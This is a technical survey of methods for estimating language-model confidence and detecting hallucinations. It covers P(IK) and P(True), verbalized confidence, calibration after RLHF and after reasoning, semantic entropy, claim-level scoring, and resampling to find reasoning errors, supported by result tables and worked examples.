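Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only how hard a question is for any model. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared their P(IK) on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore contains some information about a model's own knowledge, but the differences are only five to seven percentage points.

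P(IK) also depends on other text in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. On GSM8K, it generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions produced lower values than correct ones, but still misled the model somewhat.

A sudden drop in P(IK) partway through a solution does not necessarily mark an error. The value head produces a number at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained and read it only at the last token of the input, so its values at earlier tokens have no established meaning. P(IK) also estimates whether the model will reach the right answer, not whether the current step is right. It could stay high after a slip that the model is likely to correct, or be low at a correct step in a hard problem.

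Training a model to predict whether it can solve a problem can damage its ability to solve it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. After supervised training on the decisions alone, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions left performance essentially unchanged. Qwen3 4B trained this way also predicted its success in mathematics slightly better than agreement among five sampled answers did, with an F1 score (averaged over the two decisions) of 0.80 against 0.78. It used about 151 tokens per question, without first writing a solution.

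### Stating confidence in words

If a provider hides token probabilities, a user can still ask the model to state its confidence in writing. This takes little extra compute, because the model can do so in the same response as the answer. But the stated number is itself generated text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may reflect the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning, and need not match any internal probability.

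Models also tend to state only a few different confidence values. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose one of ten confidence ranges. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct chose one of the top two ranges for more than 80% of its answers, although only 72% of its answers were correct. If a model states 95% confidence for 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 85% for the rest, the AUROC is only 0.60, because in most pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both have the same stated confidence.

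Recalibration cannot separate answers that have the same stated confidence. A user with labelled examples can learn to read "95%" as 72%, but still cannot tell which of the answers marked 95% are wrong. Token probabilities preserve finer differences, and the usual way to calibrate them is to fit a temperature or an offset on labelled data (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training the model to state better-calibrated confidence substantially lowered its confidence in wrong answers without reducing accuracy. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training aimed at calibration, stated values still clustered on a few numbers shared by right and wrong answers.

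P(True) is not always the better choice, though. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) across three models. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while stated confidence scored 0.812.

### What chat training does to calibration

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 for one of two options becomes 0.76. The adjustment requires token probabilities and leaves AUROC unchanged. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature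 change cannot repair.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from that answer would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support the assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

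Reinforcement learning gives no such incentive. If one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that varies its answer in those proportions is rewarded on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of attempts, while one that always gives the first answer is rewarded on 70%. Maximising reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size, while chat models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than one trained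 further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than learning the chat format does. Because these experiments measured agreement between samples, they also show that chat training can distort sampling consistency.

### What long reasoning does

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, which makes the probability of the final answer hard to interpret. Once a trace has concluded that the answer is C, the model is likely to write C whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this significantly biases the token probabilities of the final choice.

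Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration also applies less well when a model reasons step by step. It requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, which it usually cannot do on a hard mathematics problem. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

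The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5 32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary chat version, although their accuracy was almost the same. AUROC improved only from 0.769 to 0.782. Calibration got worse when they edited the reasoning traces to remove behaviours such as considering alternatives.

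*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. More reasoning increased calibration error on these questions, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the increase means the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This result is compatible with that of Yoon and colleagues, because reasoning can also correct wrong answers to other questions.

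A third comparison, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), does conflict with their results. It found that reasoning improved precision and calibration error but reduced AUROC by 23.3%, and that higher precision accounted for the better calibration. Higher accuracy can easily improve calibration on its own. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.05, but its confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yet Yoon and colleagues found a case where accuracy fell by seven points while both calibration and AUROC improved. The type of answer may explain the difference, since Yoon and colleagues used short answers and multiple-choice questions, while the third comparison scored individual parts of long answers. The third comparison is therefore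 more relevant to locating errors, and its results are less encouraging.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates a model's confidence before reasoning, which is about whether it can solve the question, from its confidence after reasoning, which is about whether a particular answer is right. This is much like the distinction between P(IK) and P(True).

### Self-evaluation in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues included a modified version of self-evaluation in OpenHalDet. They used chat models and gave no worked examples. They told the model to act as a strict teacher and to end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model can therefore write other text before its verdict, and replies averaged 68 tokens in their timing test. The detector uses the verdict's probability when it is available. Otherwise it reads the verdict from the text, and the score is either 0 or 1.

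The table gives the AUROC for self-evaluation on a scale of 100, with its rank in brackets. There are 17 entries because Li and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT in two versions.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 68.46 (10) | 71.55 (8) | 76.85 (2) | 73.91 (3) |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 59.22 (8) | 72.95 (4) | 56.66 (13) | 53.99 (14) |
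| Summaries | 59.34 (7) | 63.62 (6) | 60.21 (4) | 61.57 (5) |
| Mathematics | 75.84 (4) | 79.84 (6) | 77.25 (1) | 81.90 (4) |
| Science problems | 57.69 (10) | 65.92 (10) | 71.40 (7) | 70.92 (4) |
| Code | 77.40 (1) | 68.67 (4) | 64.50 (1) | 61.55 (6) |
| Tool calls | 59.56 (14) | 62.86 (10) | 79.32 (4) | 72.09 (6) |
| Multilingual reading | 52.24 (16) | 50.46 (17) | 54.18 (14) | 63.34 (7) |
| All datasets | 67.19 (9) | 69.72 (7) | 71.77 (3) | 70.59 (3) |

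Self-evaluation came third overall on both Qwen3 models. The two detectors ahead of it read the model's internal states and learn from labelled answers, so self-evaluation was the best method that needed no training. It was only average on the Llama models. Its most consistent results were in mathematics, although Qwen3 14B's score there averages 99.85 on SVAMP, which has simple word problems, and 63.95 on GSM8K, whose problems usually take more steps. The code results are imprecise. HumanEval had only 33 test examples for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC of 86.74 runs from 72.61 to 96.96.

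Li and colleagues also asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 1. Across all datasets, this method scored 6 to 12 points lower than self-evaluation, depending on the model. In the timing test, it took 11 seconds per 100 examples, compared with 174 for self-evaluation and about 440 for most of the sampling methods. Much of self-evaluation's time goes to generating the text before the verdict, which the original single-token method avoids.

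These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so a detector can do well partly by recognising hard questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) removes this advantage by comparing only right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Over 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC of P(True) averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.441 to 0.724. A detector that scores single steps or claims also lacks this advantage, because it has to rank parts of one response.

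## Semantic entropy and the checking of separate claims

Every sampling method needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Comparing the wording is too strict, because a model may phrase the same fact in several ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping sampled answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. They called this measure semantic entropy. It originally gave one score per question. A year later the same researchers and Jannik Kossen adapted it to score the separate claims in a biography, and other researchers have since scored claims and entities in different ways.

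### How semantic entropy works

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 |
| It's Canberra | 2 |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 |
| Sydney | 2 |
| It's Sydney | 1 |
| Melbourne | 1 |

There are six wordings but only three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The entropy over the wordings is 1.70. The entropy over the meanings is

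SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

If all six wordings had meant Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.70, but the semantic entropy would be 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30.

To form the groups, the software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other according to an NLI model, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before both answers because "Paris" alone entails nothing about capitals. They checked 300 answers by hand and found that the NLI model was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

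Mistakes in grouping change the score. For a question about when a television service launched, the system put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups because the first entails the second, but not the other way round. This produced a high entropy although the answers were compatible. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the system made the opposite mistake and treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

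The calculation above is the discrete version of the method, which uses only counts and therefore suits black-box models. When token probabilities are available, the probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it, p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), where x is the prompt. The 2023 formula then averages −log p(c | x) over the groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, although the true entropy is 0.33. The later version rescales the group probabilities to add up to one and weights each group by its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, reports that this worked much better. OATML also fixed bugs that had made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

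OATML recommends sampling about five answers per question and estimates that this, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. Small samples tend to understate the entropy because any meaning that does not appear in them is treated as impossible. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) used a Bayesian estimate that draws more samples for harder questions and reached the same AUROC with 59% as many samples.

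### Results on short answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the method to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a different one, depending only on random sampling. The definition excludes misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

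They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and simple mathematics. Each dataset contributed 400 test questions, and each question received ten sampled answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples and a list of the sampled answers | 0.698 |
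| Entropy over token sequences, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The comparison with ungrouped entropy is the most informative because the two scores differ mainly in the grouping, so grouping seems to account for a gain of about 0.10. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller for today's larger models.

Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so in the Australian example it is 0.90 whether the answer being judged is Canberra or Melbourne. This did little harm in these tests because the answer being judged came from a separate run at a temperature of 0.1, and such an answer usually belongs to the largest group. It could matter more when checking a claim in the middle of a long text, because that claim may fall outside the largest group.

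### The biography experiment

Two biographies of the same person may agree on some claims and differ on others, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would be of little use. Farquhar and colleagues rejected one alternative, prefix resampling, in which the model rewrites each sentence several times from the text before it. They did so because the new sentences often changed the subject, with one describing the person's family and the next their profession. Such variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention next and has little to do with whether the original sentence is true.

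They instead turned each claim into questions, in five steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer. The prompt asks it to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to give away the facts in the claim.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
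4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

Each claim therefore requires 18 new answers. The grouping rule was looser than before. Two answers belonged together if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method set the entropy to its maximum.

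The test set, FactualBio, consists of biographies GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The researchers checked all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 to be false.

They compared the method with two forms of self-evaluation. In the simpler one, which they call self-check, they show GPT-4 the preceding text and the claim, and ask whether the claim is likely to be true. In the other, an adaptation of P(True), they list the new answers to a question as "brainstormed ideas" and ask whether the original answer is true. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they ran this prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the probability.

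Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. It also did best on a second measure, the accuracy of the claims left after removing the most suspect ones, averaged over different cut-offs. Before any removal, 70% of the claims were true. A perfect detector that removed 30 claims, a fifth of the total, would raise this to 87.5%. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when less than a fifth of the claims were removed, but P(True) was slightly more accurate when the share reached a fifth.

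This is reasonable evidence that an answer-level method can be made to work on claims, but the test was small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.09, or more if errors cluster in certain biographies. The self-check baseline was at a disadvantage because it uses one reply where semantic entropy uses 18, and because it has only two possible scores and cannot rank claims that receive the same one. The adapted P(True) is a fairer comparison because it can use the same new answers as semantic entropy.

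Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how GPT-4 divided the text into claims in every case. They identified the questions as the main source of error, because some missed obvious parts of the claim. They asked for three questions twice to improve coverage.

### Checking claims against whole responses

The questions were a serious weakness in a later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, who tested a version with one question per claim and six answers per question. On biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best AUROC was 0.654, compared with 0.794 for checking whether ten other full responses entailed each claim. The question method did worse than this check for all five models, on both biographies and scientific topics, and also did worse than asking the model to state its confidence.

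The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good question. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, and disagreement between them is not a sign of error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has a single answer but reveals the claim being checked. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, is easier to turn into a good question. The 2024 experiment used larger claims than this one, which may be why its questions worked better.

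Another difference may matter. Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim among the answers they group, whereas Bouchard and colleagues' formula compares the new answers only with one another. If a biography gives Marie Curie's year of birth as 1868 and all six new answers are "1867", Bouchard and colleagues' formula gives the false claim the best possible score because the new answers agree perfectly.

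Checking claims against full responses avoids writing questions altogether. It is essentially what SelfCheckGPT does with sentences, and the simplest score is the share of responses that entail the claim. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, tried to improve on this share by using the relations between claims. They split several responses into claims, merge the duplicates and draw a graph with a link between a response and each claim it entails. The number of links from a claim then corresponds to the simple share. Their preferred score is closeness centrality, which for a connected graph with V nodes is

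C(v) = (V − 1) / Σᵤ d(v, u),

where d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path from v to u.

For example, suppose there are four responses. Claim A appears in all four, B in the first three and C in the first two. Claim X appears only in the first response and claim Y only in the fourth. X and Y each have one link, so their simple shares are equal, but X appears alongside A, B and C, while Y appears alongside only A. The distances from X to the other eight nodes add up to 20, which gives a closeness of 8/20, or 0.40. The distances from Y add up to 24, which gives 8/24, or 0.33. A claim therefore scores higher when its response also contains widely shared claims. In the experiments, false claims were further from other claims on average.

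Jiang and colleagues tested this on claims about 100 subjects from each of two datasets. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives AUROCs with ten responses per subject. The combined score adds the model's stated confidence to the simple share.

| Dataset and model | P(True) | Simple share | Combined score | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.609 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
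| Biographies, GPT-4 | 0.756 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.855 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 70B | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| PopQA subjects, GPT-3.5 | 0.614 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| PopQA subjects, GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| PopQA subjects, Llama 3 70B | 0.572 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.784 |

Closeness was best in every row, but its lead over the simple share was only 0.016 to 0.046. Part of this lead may come from breaking ties, because with ten responses the share can take only a few values. For GPT-3.5's biographies, adding stated confidence to the share closed more than half of the gap.

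The advantage almost disappeared in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. The best of five graph scores beat claim entailment by at most 0.009, and did slightly worse in two of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph also requires more computation. A typical response contained about 25 claims, so checking them against ten responses takes 250 comparisons. The merged list for the graph was about three times as long, and building it requires splitting all the responses into claims. For newer models, the simple share therefore seems the better choice.

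A system can also use claim scores to edit a response, by dropping the claims with the least support and having a model rewrite the rest as a coherent text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims about people, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. This also made the biographies much shorter and removed some true claims.

### Claim scores from token probabilities

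*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that requires grey-box access and scores claims without generating more responses. The method is based on the observation that a word can have a low probability for three reasons: the model could have made a different kind of claim at that point, used a synonym, or given a different fact. Only the last reason suggests an error.

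Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), uses an NLI model to separate the three. Suppose the model has written "She was a doctor", and the most likely words at the last position were "doctor" (0.30), "physician" (0.20), "lawyer" (0.10) and "native" (0.40), which would have begun a claim about where she came from. The software puts each alternative in place of "doctor" and compares the result with the original. "Physician" entails it, "lawyer" contradicts it, and "native" is neutral and drops out. The score for the word is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it:

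CCP = (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83.

The raw probability of "doctor" was only 0.30. Fadeeva and colleagues score a claim by multiplying the CCPs of its words, counting function words such as "the" as 1, and subtracting the product from one. In their timing test, using CCP added 8% to the time needed to generate the biographies and score them by raw probability, or 3% with a smaller NLI model.

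They tested CCP on biographies of famous people. With automatic labels based on Wikipedia, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four models writing in English, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for raw probability and 0.53 to 0.61 for P(True). People also labelled 100 claims by one of these models, Vicuna 13B. On these claims, CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.68 for P(True) and 0.72 for the automatic fact-checker, which could consult Wikipedia. A sample of 100 claims is too small to establish that token probabilities detect errors better than a fact-checker with access to Wikipedia. However, the automatic labels matched the human labels only 77.2% of the time, so many of them are wrong, which probably lowered the measured AUROC of every method.

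CCP did much worse on single entities. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the HalluEntity benchmark, which divides 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short units. The paper calls these units entities, although they include ordinary words such as "he". GPT-4o used existing true-or-false labels on claims to label the entities, and the researchers corrected the results. For example, if "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the place name is the hallucinated entity. About 15% of the entities were hallucinated, so random scores would give an AUC-PR of about 0.15.

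They compared five scores based on token probabilities. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus scores only keywords such as names and nouns, and raises the score of a word if the model's attention links it to earlier doubtful words. These are the results with probabilities from Llama 3 8B:

| Score | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 |
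| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 |

CCP flagged essentially every entity at the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall. At the corresponding threshold for Focus, 38% of the entities it flagged were false, and it flagged 66% of all false entities. Some of Focus's lead probably comes from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are easy to recognise as harmless. It was much worse at telling true names from false ones, and often flagged correct names.

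These figures do not refute the earlier results for CCP, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies but the probabilities came from Llama and other open models. SelfCheckGPT found that this kind of substitution worked badly. Fadeeva and colleagues avoided it because, they argued, another model's probabilities do not reflect what the model that wrote the text was uncertain about. HalluEntity therefore tests how well one model's probabilities can be used to find another model's errors.

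Yeh and colleagues left out semantic entropy and other sampling methods because these don't score individual tokens, and concluded that they are hard to use for locating errors. That seems too pessimistic, since the benchmark's own labels came from transferring verdicts on claims to the words of the text, and a claim's sampling score could be transferred in the same way. If the samples support the date of birth but not the place, the suspect words are those that appear only in the claim about the place.

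*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) trained small classifiers on models' internal states, which requires white-box access. The classifiers performed about as well on long texts as methods that need several samples, with up to 100 times less computation.

### Lost context and missing claims

Splitting a text into claims can remove information needed to judge them. "He won it again two years later" cannot be checked without knowing who won what, and when. To avoid this problem in plot summaries, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own before splitting it into claims. This rewriting can introduce errors, because a model that replaces "he" with the wrong name turns a true claim into a false one.

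A text can also be false even though all its claims are true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 subjects on average, and showed that models can write biographies that combine true facts about different people with the same name. A detector that checks each claim separately would find no false claim, because the error lies in presenting the facts as one person's life. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can be separated and understood alone. That assumption is even harder to defend for a chain of reasoning, because each step depends on earlier ones.

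Like SelfCheckGPT, scoring a claim by the share of responses that entail it also penalizes true but minor details that other responses leave out. Asking a direct question about the detail avoids this, since every answer has to address it, but brings back the problem of writing good questions.

### Why entropy alone can hide a contradiction

Instead of grouping answers, a detector can label each sample by its stance on a claim: it entails the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. Taking the entropy over these stances looks like a natural extension of semantic entropy, but it can give a low score to a claim that nearly every sample contradicts. If 2 of 25 samples entail the claim and 23 contradict it, the entropy is

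H = −(0.08 ln 0.08 + 0.92 ln 0.92) = 0.28 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. This is well below the 0.69 for an even split between two stances, so a detector that treats low entropy as a sign of truth would accept the claim. The share of contradicting samples, however, is 0.92.

| Entail | Contradict | Do not mention | Entropy | Entailing share | Contradicting share |
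|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 12 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 23 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 23 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it does not distinguish a claim that most samples support from one that most contradict or one that most omit. The share of samples that entail the claim identifies the supported one, but only the share that contradict it separates contradiction from omission. A detector that keeps both shares can flag a contradicted claim immediately and reserve direct questions for claims that most samples omit.

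The method from the biography experiment has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the claim is that Marie Curie was born in 1868 and the three new answers are all "1867". The four items form groups of one and three, with an entropy of 0.56. If the claim had been 1867 and the new answers "1867", "1867" and "1868", the group sizes and entropy would be the same, although two of the new answers would match the claim instead of none. Counting the matches would tell the two cases apart without further sampling.

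## Resampling to find the first wrong step in reasoning

Comparing a solution with others sampled from scratch is a poor way to locate reasoning errors, because each step depends on earlier ones and correct solutions can take different routes. Researchers have therefore changed where the new samples start and which part of each sample they compare.

### A slip in a three-step calculation

Suppose a teacher has 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 9 pupils. Each pupil should get 9 pens, but a model writes:

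1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 − 15 = 71
3. 71 / 9 = 7.89

The first error is in step 2, which should give 81. Step 3 divides correctly but starts from the wrong number.

With free resampling, the model solves the whole problem ten more times. Suppose seven of the new solutions go through 96, 81 and 9. Two take another valid route and never mention 96. They count the 15 pens as one box and 7 pens, which leaves 10 full boxes and one loose pen, or 81 pens. The tenth solution repeats the slip. Eight samples then support step 1, but only one supports each of steps 2 and 3. A detector would flag steps 2 and 3 equally, and if more samples had counted in boxes, it might have flagged step 1 as well.

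Prefix resampling keeps the steps written so far and regenerates only the next one. After step 1, nine of ten continuations give 81, and only one gives 71, the result in the original step 2. After steps 1 and 2, nine of ten divide 71 by 9, as the original step 3 does, and one rechecks the subtraction. Because most continuations match step 3 but not step 2, the detector flags only step 2.

A third method lets each continuation run to the end and counts how many reach the known answer. Nine of ten succeed from step 1 but only one of ten from step 2, so the success rate drops sharply at the step with the error. Finally, one can ask "What is 96 − 15?" without the rest of the solution. If all ten replies are 81, step 2 is wrong. The same test finds no error in 12 × 8 = 96 or 71 / 9 = 7.89.

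| Step | Free samples that support it | Regenerated steps that match it | Completions from it that reach 9 | Answer to a separate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 96 |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 81 |
| 71 / 9 = 7.89 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.89 |

The counts are invented, but experiments on real models have run into each of these patterns.

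### Free samples on mathematics, logic and biographies

Wen and colleagues tested free resampling on reasoning and on biographies, using Jiang and colleagues' graph-based score, which rates a claim by its links to the sampled responses. For each of three models, they collected 300 mathematics responses and 300 logic responses that contained a wrong step. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each, and a human checker agreed with it on 93.9% of 180 responses.

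They compared the graph-based score with their own method, embedding perturbation, which generates no new text. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The adversarial version of the method shifts all the embeddings very slightly in a direction that makes the whole response less probable. Each token's score is the resulting fall in its log-probability:

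Pert(xₜ) = log Pr(xₜ | H) − log Pr(xₜ | Ĥ),

where H stands for the original embeddings of the preceding tokens and Ĥ for the shifted ones. A step's score is the highest score among its tokens. A second version adds random noise 20 times and measures how much the log-probability varies.

A token the model has worked out from earlier text should be sensitive to small changes in that text. In the example of the football players who swapped positions, a perturbation lowered the probability of the wrong word "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, but lowered that of the harmless word "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248.

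The table shows the share of faulty responses in which the top 10% included the first wrong step. The 95% margin of error is at most about 0.06.

| Task and model | Graph-based sampling | Least likely token | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
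| Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Logic, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Logic, Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Sampling was hardly better than the probability of the least likely token, which the model already computes while generating the response. Perturbation was clearly better, although it still missed the first error in more than half of the responses. It also requires white-box access, because the adversarial version uses the model's gradients (the direction in which each embedding must move to change the output).

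On claims in celebrity biographies, graph-based sampling instead outperformed adversarial perturbation, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.678 for Llama and 0.878 against 0.599 for Qwen.

### Testing the explanation for the reversal

Wen and colleagues explain each result separately. They argue that in reasoning, sampling also flags the steps that follow the first error, as in the pens example. In biographies, a false claim may have little to do with the text before it, so slightly changing that text's embeddings does not affect the claim much.

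As a rough test of the account of reasoning, suppose that sampling perfectly separates the correct early steps from the first error and everything after it, but cannot rank the steps in that second group. If the error comes halfway through a long response, the 10% of steps ranked most suspect will include it 20% of the time by chance, and the top 20% will include it 40% of the time. For Llama on mathematics, the actual figures were 21% and 28%. The shortfall from 40% to 28% suggests that sampling also flags some correct early steps or gives some first errors a good score. Differences in where the errors occur could explain part of the gap.

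The sampling temperature is another possible cause. Wen and colleagues set it to 0.2 for the reasoning tasks, which makes samples very similar. In the football example, the wrong word "left" had a probability of 0.773 and the right word "right" had 0.222. If these are the probabilities at temperature 1, then at 0.2 the model writes "left" 99.8% of the time from that point, so resampling would almost never produce "right". A low temperature also means that the responses being tested will mostly contain errors the model makes repeatedly, which agreement between samples cannot expose.

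They repeated the test at a temperature of 0.5 with 120 responses in each setting, and the coverage of graph-based sampling did not rise for any model on either task. Coverage for Llama on mathematics was 0.18. This is evidence against temperature as the main cause, but it is not strong, because the model would still write "left" 92% of the time at 0.5. SelfCheckGPT drew its samples at a temperature of 1.

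The method also changed between the two kinds of text. To apply the graph to reasoning, Wen and colleagues converted each sentence into an embedding and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. Because "96 − 15 = 71" and "96 − 15 = 81" differ by a single digit, they could easily land in the same group, and a sample that contradicts the step would then count as supporting it. The measure of success changed too. Flagging any false claim in a biography improves the AUROC, but flagging a false step after the first error in a calculation uses up a place in the top 10%.

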